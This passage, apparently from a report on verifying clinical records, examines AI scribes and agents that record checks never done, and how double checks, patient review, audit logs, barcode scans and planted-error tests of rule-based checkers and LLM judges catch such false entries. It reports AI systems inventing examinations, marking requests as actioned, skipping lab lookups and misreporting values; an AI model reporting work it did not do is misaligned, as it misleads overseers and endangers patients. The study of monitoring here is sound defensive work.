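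Trust in the software can make reviewers worse at tasks they would do well alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

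When the AI's rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the images throughout, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

A scribe that has been right for weeks could build trust in the same way. The effect might be weaker for false completions, though, because a doctor can remember that she didn't listen to a chest, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement. Her memory can't help with entries about things she didn't do herself, such as an agent's lookup. The review also cautions that the studies it found had not directly tested whether language models' fluent prose makes people trust them more.

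The best evidence in favour of human review comes from older software. *For the record* reports that review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match a study of 217 dictated notes by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*. In that study a professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the doctor signed it, so the result supports paying a trained editor more than it supports relying on the doctor's signature. Speech-recognition errors also tend to be odd words, which stand out, whereas an invented normal examination looks just like the rest of the note.

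Doctors have missed some AI scribe errors in real use, even though they were present for the conversation. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a note that said a doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug. In another case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the covering of the nerves. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told of a condition that the test had not found. These cases don't show how often review fails.

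None of the experiments with AI drafts or ratings varied how much time reviewers had, so the effect of time pressure on catching false entries is still mostly inferred. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups of doctors the same drafts with the same planted errors, and allowing one group two minutes a note and the other five.

A doctor who notices a false entry still has to choose the right correction. If Mrs Hale's doctor had spotted "Allergy check done, none known" at sign-off, deleting the line would have made the note accurate, but she would have been safer if the doctor had also asked her about allergies. The doctor would also have had to correct every copy of the claim, including the allergy list and any letter already on its way to the family doctor. If an AI agent can submit orders without a signature, the patient may receive the first dose before anyone has read the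 agent's report.

### Asking a second person

Hospitals have long used a second person to catch the first one's mistakes, especially with dangerous drugs. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse says something like "I've got four millilitres, that's right, isn't it?", so the second nurse already has an answer in mind and is likely to find reasons to agree with it.

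The benefit of a second check depends on how often the second person misses an error that the first has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Two nurses' signatures on a chart don't show whether the second nurse checked independently. If each nurse misses one error in ten and they work independently, both will miss one in a hundred. If the second nurse always accepts the first one's answer, both will miss one in ten, the same as one nurse working alone.

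*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured how nurses do these checks in practice. Observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these (92.5%), an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%), and an independent check for only 36 (1.0%). For these doses, double-checking had no clear association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

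This is good evidence that primed checks do little, although it can't rule out a modest benefit. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 are too few to analyse. Double checks did better where they were optional. Nurses chose to do them for 416 of 1,577 such doses, and errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gets a more attentive second look. But nurses may also have double-checked more in quieter moments, when they would have made fewer errors anyway.

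By the same figures, nearly all of the second signatures were false completions if they were meant to certify an independent check, but most were true if they meant only that two nurses had looked at the drug together.

Asking a second doctor to read Mrs Hale's note would be a very weak double check, because he would see "Allergy check done, none known" and have nothing to compare it with. To check the claim independently, he would have to ask Mrs Hale himself, ideally before reading the line. For an agent's potassium order, the pharmacist would open the laboratory results before reading the agent's summary of them. Software can help by hiding the first answer until the second person has entered theirs, but this takes time, and a nurse can still call out the answer across the room.

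Independent reviewers have another use, which is to estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 false entries in a batch of notes, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all false entries, her 24 imply a total of 40. In general:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

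Together the reviewers found 36 errors, so an estimated 4 or so remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first caught. That is doubtful for false completions, because every reviewer can miss a plausible normal finding, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. The method fails altogether if the second reviewer sees the first one's list, because the overlap will then be large however many errors remain.

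### Patients who read their notes

A patient has an advantage over a second doctor because she was present for the care being recorded. She also has only one record to check, and she knows many of the facts in it better than anyone else. The table below compares what she and the signing doctor could each contradict from memory.

| What the record reports | Signing doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|
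| The doctor listened to the patient's chest | Yes | Yes |
| The patient agreed to the recording | Yes, if she was the one who asked | Yes |
| A nurse asked about allergies before the doctor arrived | No | Yes, if she was alert |
| The doctor read the latest potassium result | Yes | No |
| An agent read the latest potassium result | No | No |
| Staff counted the instruments at the end of an operation | Yes, if she was in the theatre | No, if she was under anaesthetic |

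Patients are best at catching false claims about examinations, conversations and consent. The plaintiff in the Sharp case learned from his own notes that he had supposedly agreed to a recording. Patients can also contradict a claim that their request has been dealt with. In *AI in NHS care* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, a patient who had to book through an AI system on WhatsApp complained that it would "automatically close the request as actioned" without offering the right options. The patient knew there was no appointment, even though the system had marked the request as actioned.

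Patients cannot see checks that involve reading a result or comparing two drugs. They may notice the consequences of a missed check, such as a medicine that makes them ill, but by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

In an American survey by Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), *Frequency and types of patient-reported errors*, cited by Blease and colleagues, one in five people who had read their notes reported a mistake. About 40% of those people, or roughly 8% of readers, thought the mistake was serious. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports on a survey in England in which the errors ranged from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses and medicines. Neither survey was about AI, and both counted errors of every kind, but they are a reminder that patients were already correcting records that people had written.

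There is less evidence on AI scribes. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and, separately, 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several stories described errors in AI-written notes that the patient had noticed and the professional had not. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected. The stories show that patients can catch errors that professionals miss when they sign off notes, but not how often this happens, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do.

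Many patients may not know that there is anything to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Some of those appointments would have had no scribe, and in others nobody may have told the patient. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the healthcare professional clearly committed to checking the content. Patients and hospitals could each be relying on the other to find errors.

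When a patient's memory contradicts the note, either could be wrong. She may not realize that the doctor examined her rash by looking at it while they talked, or she may have been too feverish to remember a question about allergies. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. A hospital that always sides with the record will keep false entries, but it would lose some true ones if it deleted everything patients disputed. The sensible response is to look for other evidence, such as the recording if it still exists.

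The patients whose notes contain the most errors may also be the least able to correct them. In Blease's survey, 31% of GPs who used scribes thought the tools made more errors when the patient's main language was not English, 21% when the patient had a speech impairment and 13% when the patient had a cognitive impairment. These patients may find it harder to read a note in English or to persuade a receptionist that it is wrong. A relative or interpreter who attended the visit could help.

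Even a careful reader can catch an error too late. If Mrs Hale's daughter reads the note at home the next morning, she will see at once that "none known" is wrong, but the night doctor will already have ordered the penicillin. Hospitals could ask patients about particular checks sooner, at the bedside. "Did anyone ask you about allergies today?" takes a few seconds, and a patient can answer it without reading two pages of medical prose.

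## Comparing the record with evidence left by the act

Neither Mrs Hale nor her doctor can confirm from memory that an agent read her latest potassium result. But the laboratory system stores the result, and the record system logs every request to open it. An auditor can check the agent's report against these records without having to trust the agent.

Evidence of this kind is an independent trace if it passes a test with two parts:

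1. The trace would be absent or different if the act had not happened.
2. The system that makes the claim cannot write the trace.

The file from an ECG machine passes both parts of the test. The machine produces a normal tracing only when someone attaches it to a patient, and an AI scribe cannot create the file. The words "ECG done" in a later letter fail the first part, because the writer may have copied them from the original note.

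An agent that can enter results by hand could add a potassium result of 4.1 that looks just like a laboratory value, unless the record also stores where each value came from. A hospital therefore needs to know what an agent's account can write before using any entry to check the agent's claims.

A trace must also match the check in patient, performer and time.

| Claim in the record | Trace to look for | What the trace cannot show |
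|---|---|---|
| Potassium result reviewed | The laboratory result, and a log entry for the person or agent who opened it | Whether the reader took it in |
| ECG done | The machine's file, with the patient's identity and the time | Whether anyone interpreted it |
| Medication given | Barcode scans of the wristband and the drug | Whether the patient swallowed it |
| Referral made | The order's status at the receiving service | Whether the patient will be seen in time |
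| Patient consented | A recording of the answer, or a form the patient signed | Whether she understood the question |
| Chest examined | Often only video or audio | Whether the finding was correct |
| Risks of a drug explained | Often only audio or video | Whether the patient understood them |

For a referral, the sender's own screen is not enough, as the lost orders in Spokane showed.

Physical examinations and advice leave the weakest evidence, and AI scribes have invented both. An ordinary stethoscope makes no recording, so Berdahl and colleagues had to put observers in the room.

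### One drafted note, line by line

In this invented example, Mrs Hale is home again and has a follow-up appointment by telephone. An AI scribe drafts a note with six claims, and an auditor compares each one with other evidence.

| Line in the draft | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Patient consented to recording" | The recording starts after the greeting, and there is no signed form | Unsupported |
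| "Chest clear on auscultation" | The booking system lists a telephone call | False |
| "Today's potassium reviewed, 4.0" | The laboratory reported 4.0 at 8:15, and the doctor opened the result at 10:42, during the call | Supported |
| "ECG performed" | There is no file for that day, and on the recording the doctor says "we'll get an ECG next week" | False |
| "Referred to chest clinic" | The doctor's screen shows the referral as sent, but the clinic has not received it | Sent, not received |
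| "Advised to avoid penicillin" | On the recording, the doctor gives this advice and Mrs Hale repeats it | Supported |

The doctor should delete the chest finding and, if she is worried about Mrs Hale's breathing, ask her to come in. She should change the ECG entry to a plan, order the ECG, and send the referral again. The evidence can't show whether the consent line is true, because the doctor may have asked for consent before she switched on the recording. If she remembers asking, she can record that herself.

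The auditor needed two pieces of evidence about the ECG. The file might have been missing because the machine failed to upload it, but the recording showed that the test was still to be done.

The chest finding was the easiest to disprove, since it took only the booking entry. A simple program could apply the same rule to every note, flagging a sentence when all three of these conditions hold:

- The booking system lists the visit as a telephone call, and there is no record that the patient arrived at the clinic that day.
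- The sentence presents a finding as the clinician's own, and not as the patient's account or the result of an earlier visit.
- The finding requires sight, touch or an instrument.

The rule flags "red rash on left arm" but not "patient describes a red rash". It also doesn't flag "speaking in full sentences", which a doctor can hear over the telephone. The second condition is the hardest to program because brief notes often omit who observed what.

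Fox and colleagues had no reliable list of remote consultations, but a hospital should be able to get one from its booking system. The rule does not help with in-person consultations.

### When the scan itself is false

In barcode medication administration, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The software compares both with the prescription and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. A central database logs every scan. The log seems to be excellent evidence independent of an AI scribe, which cannot scan a wristband.

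But the log shows only that a scanner read a barcode. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround, several of which can leave a false record:

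- Staff stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts and scanners, or wore them on their own belts and sleeves. A scan of the copy goes into the log as an identity check, though nobody has scanned the patient's wrist.
- Nurses recorded drugs as given before the patient had taken them. If the patient then refuses the tablet, the record is false unless the nurse goes back and changes it.
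- When a dose came in several packets, nurses scanned one packet repeatedly. The other packets might have held a different strength or a different drug.
- Nurses gave part of a dose and recorded all of it, because recording a partial dose took extra steps.
- A second nurse confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it.

Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes, many of them practical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Nurses could also override the scan and give a reason, and did so for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%). An override is better than a copied barcode because it leaves a record that the scan did not happen.

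Later studies found that workarounds were still common. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) analysed observations of 5,793 doses in four Dutch hospitals. Nurses used at least one workaround for 3,633 doses (62.7%), most often a procedural one such as not scanning at all. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). The trace may therefore be least reliable on the busiest wards, where nurses probably also have the most reason to skip checks.

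Hospitals can't rely on asking staff about workarounds. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues observed 91 shifts or parts of shifts in two Australian hospitals for *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025). Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds, though the researchers saw workarounds routinely.

Scanning seems worthwhile. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, a before-and-after study, found errors in 13.0% of scanned drugs and 19.5% of unscanned ones. All the potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. Scanning may not explain the whole difference, because nurses could have skipped it mainly when they were rushed or the drug was awkward to give. The 13.0% error rate also means a scan is far from proof that the patient got the right dose in the right way.

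The timing of the scan matters too. Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes every check before giving the drug, one patient at a time. A scan made afterwards may still be good evidence of which drug the patient received, but the safety check did not happen, because any warning would have come too late.

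An auditor can find some false scans by looking for impossible patterns. If the log shows a nurse scanning three patients in different rooms within ten seconds, she was probably scanning copies of their barcodes.

### Surgical counts, X-rays and tagged sponges

Surgeons use gauze sponges to soak up blood, and a sponge left inside a patient can cause infection or block the bowel. *Exploring Risk, Antecedents and Human Costs*, a review of Australian court cases, describes the usual safeguard. The team counts sponges and instruments before the first incision and again before closing the wound. If the totals differ, staff search for the missing item and may take an X-ray.

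*Retained surgical sponges* (Steelman, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 319 reports of sponges left in patients. Hospitals sent most of these reports between 2012 and 2017 to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Surgical teams counted the sponges in 247 cases and recorded the count as correct in 199 of those (80.6%). They did not count in 28 cases, half of them emergencies. Where the time of discovery was known, nearly half of the sponges were found only after the patient had gone home.

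A wrong count is usually not a false completion, because somebody did count. But if a nurse recorded "count correct" when nobody had counted, the entry would look the same.

A count recorded as correct is almost always right, even though it gave no warning in 80.6% of the reported cases where a sponge was left behind. Steelman and colleagues cite an estimate that surgeons leave an object behind in one operation in 5,500. If the count is recorded as correct in about four-fifths of the operations where an object is left behind, and in nearly all other operations, then only about one "correct" count in 6,800 misses an object.

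The reports also leave out counts that worked, since a sponge that staff find before closing is never retained. This probably explains why another study that Steelman and colleagues cite put counting's sensitivity, the share of retained items it detects, at 77.2%.

An X-ray is better evidence in one respect, because the image doesn't depend on anyone counting correctly. But Steelman and colleagues cite a sensitivity of only 67% for X-rays taken during surgery. *Lower gastrointestinal bleeding due to colonic fistula caused by a gossypiboma*, a case report with a literature review, cites research in which the first reading of the images missed nearly half of retained items. The reasons included poor images and radiologists who did not know that anyone suspected a lost object.

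A bigger weakness is that the decision to take the X-ray depends on the recorded count. Hospitals have routinely taken one when the count was wrong or nobody had counted, so a false "count correct" removes the usual reason for taking the X-ray that might have exposed it.

Sponges with a radio tag avoid this problem if the team scans every patient, whatever the count. Staff pass a wand over the patient, or use a mat with a built-in detector, and an alarm sounds if a tagged sponge is inside. The evidence is encouraging:

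- Antonio and Vieira (2018), in *Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles*, hid tagged sponges in a pig's abdomen. The detector found all of them in 35 rounds. That is a small test, and a detector that failed in up to about 8% of rounds could plausibly have produced the same result.
- Steelman and colleagues cite an 18-month clinical trial in which tags resolved 35 miscounts and no patient left surgery with a sponge inside.
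- They also cite a study of 2,148 emergency operations in which teams skipped the count 45.5% of the time. The tags prevented 11 retained sponges, and none was left behind.

Teams used a detector in only nine of the 319 reported cases. It found the sponge in eight, and in six of those the team had recorded the count as correct. The ninth object was a dressing with no tag. In one case the alarm sounded and the team ignored it, and in five others a detector was available but nobody used it. Steelman and colleagues estimate that correct use might have prevented up to 97.2% of the 319 cases, but these failures suggest a hospital should expect less in practice.

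### Audit logs

An audit log records who opened which part of a patient's record and when. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, American privacy rules require these logs, so hospitals there already have them. The record system writes the log automatically, so it is good evidence for checking claims such as "potassium reviewed".

The times in these logs appear to be accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with times that observers recorded during 101 clinic visits. The average difference was a minute or less for check-in and for staff logging in and out. The difference varied more from visit to visit, with a standard deviation of nearly three minutes for the end of check-in. The observers recorded log-in and log-off times for only about three-quarters of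 the visits.

The time a doctor logged in doesn't establish that she read a result. She might open the results page to check the sodium and not notice the potassium, or the laboratory might phone her with the potassium so that she knows it without opening the record. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on these logs, found 22 articles reporting that the logs miss activity outside the record. Another common criticism was that the logs lack the detail needed to follow complex work.

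These gaps matter less for an agent that can see a result only by requesting it. The auditor should look for the request in the record system's own log, because the agent's written summary of its steps is also an unverified claim.

### Video review

Video is the most direct evidence of what happened in an operating theatre, but people still have to interpret it. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a study by Rennie and colleagues of surgical time-outs in 212 blood vessel procedures in Belgium. Two raters watched the recordings, and the study found a gap between the checks teams reported and those they carried out. The raters agreed well with each other, but only moderately with their own earlier scores when they rated the same recordings again.

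In the Copenhagen checklist study by Møller and colleagues, three people rated the first five operations independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Pairs rated the next 30 together, and one researcher rated the last ten alone. The figures therefore depend partly on one group's shared judgement, though raters are unlikely to mishear whether anyone mentioned allergies.

Turley and Brindle argue that ordinary checklist audits are inherently flawed because the person reporting the team's compliance belongs to the team and may feel pressure to give a good report. They also think a visiting observer can change how staff behave, whereas staff gradually stop noticing a permanent camera.

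A single device can also record both weak and strong evidence of a check. *Increasing Completion Rate and Benefits of Checklists* describes smart glasses that show the surgeon the checklist, store the time when the surgeon confirms each item, and record audio. The audio is better evidence that the team discussed an item than the stored time, which shows only that the surgeon confirmed it.

### When a trace is missing

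A missing trace does not prove that the act was not done, and this is the main objection to all these comparisons. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* (Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues, 2026) examines an English hospital trust that uses barcodes to track medical devices. One member of staff estimated that the trust scanned only 5% of the products it bought. Another interviewee warned that a hospital may use a product that never appears in the log: "we've never scanned it, it doesn't mean we don't use it."

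Missing barcode scans can mislead auditors about drugs in the same way. In *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) observed 44 Norwegian nurses administering 884 medications. The nurses did not scan 259 of these (29%), but 196 of those had no barcode, and an auditor who treated every missing scan as a missed dose would have been wrong nearly every time.

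A missing trace is stronger evidence that an act was not done when the act usually leaves one. Suppose a ward records 1,000 doses as given, but nurses gave only 950. They scanned 71% of the doses they gave, as in Norway, and one of the 50 they did not give. The log then lacks a scan for about 325 doses, of which 49 (15%) were not given. If the nurses had scanned 99% of the doses they gave, the log would lack a scan for only about 59 doses, of which the same 49 (more than 80%) were not given.

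A hospital should therefore watch a sample of acts being done and measure what share of them leave a trace before it draws any conclusion from a missing trace. For a blood test, the share should be close to 100%, because the laboratory reports nearly every sample it analyses. For a chest examination in a room with only a microphone, it may be low.

A missing trace alone leaves a claim unsupported without proving it false, but that is often reason enough to act for the patient's safety. Asking Mrs Hale about her allergies takes less than a minute, so a doctor who finds no evidence of the first conversation should ask again. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, so it makes sense to search for the missing images before repeating it.

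### The privacy cost of recording more

Hospitals could close many of these gaps by recording more, but the recordings would capture patients undressed, unconscious or talking about things they have told nobody else. In Copenhagen, patients and staff had to give written consent. The researchers switched the system off if anyone refused, and they excluded one operation after the patient withdrew consent. These rules are reasonable, but they leave some operations out of the data, and the teams that refuse may work differently from those that agree.

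Staff have privacy interests too, and ignoring them can make the evidence less reliable. If managers discipline nurses over missing scans, a nurse whose patient has lost his wristband has a good reason to scan a spare barcode kept on the doorjamb, which records a scan even though no one checked the patient's wristband.

Hospitals should start with booking entries, laboratory results, device files and access logs, because these need no new recording. Audio is worth keeping to check claims about acts that leave no other trace, such as advising a patient about a drug's risks. A hospital could keep the audio until the doctor has signed the note and an auditor has checked a random sample, then delete it. It would need to tell patients about this before recording starts, because a patient who agrees to let software draft a note has not necessarily agreed to let an auditor listen.

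## Automated checkers and tests with planted errors

An auditor can compare one agent's report with the laboratory system in a few minutes, but a hospital whose agents complete thousands of tasks a month needs software to do most of the checking. It could use a rule-based checker, which tests each log against fixed conditions, or an LLM judge. The hospital also has to find out how many false reports the checker misses. This is hard to measure with ordinary logs because they may contain errors nobody has noticed, so researchers test checkers on logs in which they have planted errors themselves.

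### How a planted-error test works

Suppose an agent correctly reads Mrs Hale's potassium result, orders a replacement and reports both steps. To test a checker with this run, a researcher does the following:

1. Copy the log.
2. Delete the potassium lookup from the copy, but leave the order and the final message as they were.
3. Give the checker the original and the copy separately.
4. Record whether it flags each one.

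The researcher knows exactly what is wrong with the copy, so no clinician has to label anything. Software engineers have used the same method, called mutation testing, for half a century.

The simplest score is the detection rate, the share of faulty copies that the checker flags. But a checker can get a high rate by flagging nearly everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the logs of a simulated customer-support agent. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty copies but also all 100 correct runs, so its warnings didn't help tell the two apart.

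Paired discrimination, written Δ, corrects for this. For *n* pairs of an original and its faulty copy:

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) ÷ *n*

Here *b*₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the checker flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. The score equals the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged. A perfect checker scores 1, while one that always flags, never flags or guesses scores about 0.

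A judge might read 100 pairs and flag both runs in 50, only the copy in 30, only the original in 5 and neither in 15. Its detection rate would be 80%, but Δ would be only 0.25 because it would also flag 55 of the originals.

The difference matters most when the judge reads only the agent's final message. Deleting the potassium lookup doesn't change that message, so the judge can't tell the altered copy from the original. A larger model in Mohammadi's test still flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the originals just as often. The detection rates alone would have wrongly suggested that it could catch these errors.

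### Faults planted in the work of clinical agents

Ghafouri used this method to test judges of clinical agents. Two language models worked as agents on the 300 tasks in *MedAgentBench* and 15 extra tasks about replacing potassium or magnesium. Each agent did every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs.

A run could serve as an original only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader, which uses reference answers and rules about the orders, and a stricter rule-based checker. When no agent run qualified, Ghafouri scripted one from the benchmark's reference solution. This gave 193 correct originals, 56 of them scripted. Of the 34 originals that ordered medication, 32 were scripted, so the study has few examples of how agents order drugs unscripted.

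Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of fault, and another 60 copies with harmless changes, such as fields in a different order. Six models that anyone can download judged every run under eight combinations of evidence and instructions. The harmless changes had little effect on their verdicts.

Judges that saw only the task and the final answer, and had to give an overall verdict, could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged (Δ = −0.01). They also flagged 56% of the correct runs. The table shows the results when Ghafouri told the judges to examine each step and gave them increasing amounts of evidence.

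| What the judges saw | Δ, answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, answer changed by the fault | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The record system's replies made the biggest difference to false alarms. Adding them to the calls raised Δ by 0.39 across all faults and by 0.64 for misreported values. If the agent's answer says "potassium 4.1" but the system returned 3.1, a judge needs the system's reply to detect the error.

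Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps the reasoning repeated the wrong value and made it look better supported. A hospital that builds a judge should give it the system's replies and consider leaving out the agent's reasoning.

The wording of the instructions mattered less, changing Δ by at most 0.10 when the evidence was the same. Mohammadi found a larger effect with a single model that saw every step of the customer-support runs. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 1.00 when the model was told to check each step and 0.69 when it was told to assess only the reply.

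### Rules and judges on the same faults

Ghafouri then tested the benchmark's grader, the rule-based checker and the judges on the same 416 faulty copies. The judges saw the full log, including the agent's reasoning. The percentages are detection rates.

| Planted fault | Copies | Grader | Rule-based checker | Average of six judges | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
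| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
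| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because the order was still correct and the grader did not evaluate how the agent reached it. It caught every false completion because the required order was missing. But a hospital can't use a grader like this on real work, because nobody has written the right answers in advance.

The rule-based checker caught every skipped check and every false completion. Simple rules can detect both errors. If the log contains an order for potassium, it must also contain an earlier request for that patient's potassium result. If the AI reports in its final message that it placed an order, the log must contain a matching request.

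The test's design makes these perfect scores less impressive. The planted faults broke rules that the checker was written to enforce, and the originals had to pass the checker before they entered the study, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. The result shows that rules can express these two checks, but not that a hospital could write good rules for everything its agents do.

Mohammadi's test shows how a rule can fail on real work. A rule that required the agent's steps to follow a set order caught all 50 planted faults of one type, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. On runs by an actual agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the main checker had passed. Many of those 27 had probably just reached the result by a different route.

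The judges' 95% for skipped checks also partly reflects a tendency to flag that kind of task, whether or not the agent had skipped anything. Ghafouri reports a Δ of no more than 0.74 for faults that involve missing steps, so if the judges flagged 95% of the copies, they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching originals.

The average judge missed one in five false completions, even though it had the whole log and the log contained no order. Judges may be better at checking an agent's steps than its closing message. When Mohammadi told a model to check each step, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it did poorly on invented promises in the reply, flagging one of the four in the test every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

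Rules and judges work well together because they miss different faults. The checker had no rule that caught wrong codes and missed most wrong units, while a majority of judges caught all of both. If a run counts as detected when either the checker or the majority flags it, the two together caught 97% of all faults without using the reference answers. For every fault type except misreported values, at least one of the two methods had a 100% detection rate, so all the remaining misses must be misreported values. About 12 of those 60 faults were missed, or 20%, compared with 3% of faults overall.

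Some judges detected these wrong values but still rated them safe. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. A hospital might do better to use a judge to check whether the report matches the record, and let a clinician decide whether a mismatch is dangerous.

Adding more judges or choosing a medical one didn't solve the problem. Combining all six raised Δ only from 0.81, the best single judge's score, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, did worse overall than the general model of the same size. It was also the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, passing four of the nine.

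Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to a hospital. The tasks were short and all ran on one simulated record system. Because that system never saves orders, Ghafouri could not test whether a checker would notice a lost order like those in Spokane. Each copy had only one fault, and Ghafouri used fixed rules, not clinicians, to rate how much harm each fault could do. Each fault also left evidence in the log for the judges to find. That may help explain why they did so much better than Advani's judges, which barely beat guessing on customer-service runs.

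### Errors the agents made themselves

Planted faults show whether a checker can catch an error, but not how often agents make it. Ghafouri therefore also ran the rule-based checker on all 1,260 unmodified runs. In 25% of them, the agent broke at least one rule. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported as done but never submitted. The 25% covers all of these, so it isn't a rate of false completions.

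Most of the runs that broke a rule also failed the benchmark's test. Of the 587 runs that passed, the checker flagged only 9 (1.5%). In each of these, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. If Mrs Hale's potassium happened to be normal one day, such an agent would order no potassium for her without having read her result. This would not harm her that day, but the same agent would also order none on a day when her level was low.

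The 1.5% figure suggests that these agents seldom reached a correct outcome without the required steps. It may be higher for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to skip a step, and the checker can find only the omissions its rules cover.

### False alarms when errors are rare

More than two-thirds of the runs in Ghafouri's main comparison were faulty. In a hospital the share should be much lower, and this changes how much each warning is worth. If *p* is the share of runs with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct runs that the judge flags, then:

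share of warnings that are true = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two judges with the highest Δ (0.81), detected 85% of faults and flagged 3% of correct runs. Suppose a hospital's agents complete 10,000 runs a month and 1% contain a fault. The judge would flag 85 of the 100 faulty runs and about 297 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 22% of its 382 warnings would be true.

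Ghafouri gives 25% for the same case, and the difference is due to rounding. Five false alarms among the 193 originals would be a rate of 2.6%, which rounds to 3%. The unrounded rate gives 25% for this case and 63% when one run in 20 is faulty, both of which match Ghafouri's figures.

Five false alarms are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. A judge with an actual rate of 6% could have produced the same result by chance, and then only about one in eight of its warnings would be true. Mohammadi makes the same point about the model that raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. If 5% of runs had faults, anywhere from 55% to 100% of that model's warnings could be true.

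A judge whose warnings are mostly false can still save work. If a clinician needs five minutes per check, the month's 382 warnings take about 32 hours, while checking all 10,000 runs would take more than 800. But after a few weeks of mostly false warnings, she may stop reading them carefully. The judge would also miss 15 faulty runs a month.

Warnings also become less reliable as agents improve. If a quarter of runs were faulty, about 90% of this judge's warnings would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 were faulty, fewer than 3% would be. If a hospital upgrades its agent but keeps the same judge, staff may therefore start to ignore the warnings just when the remaining errors are hardest to spot.

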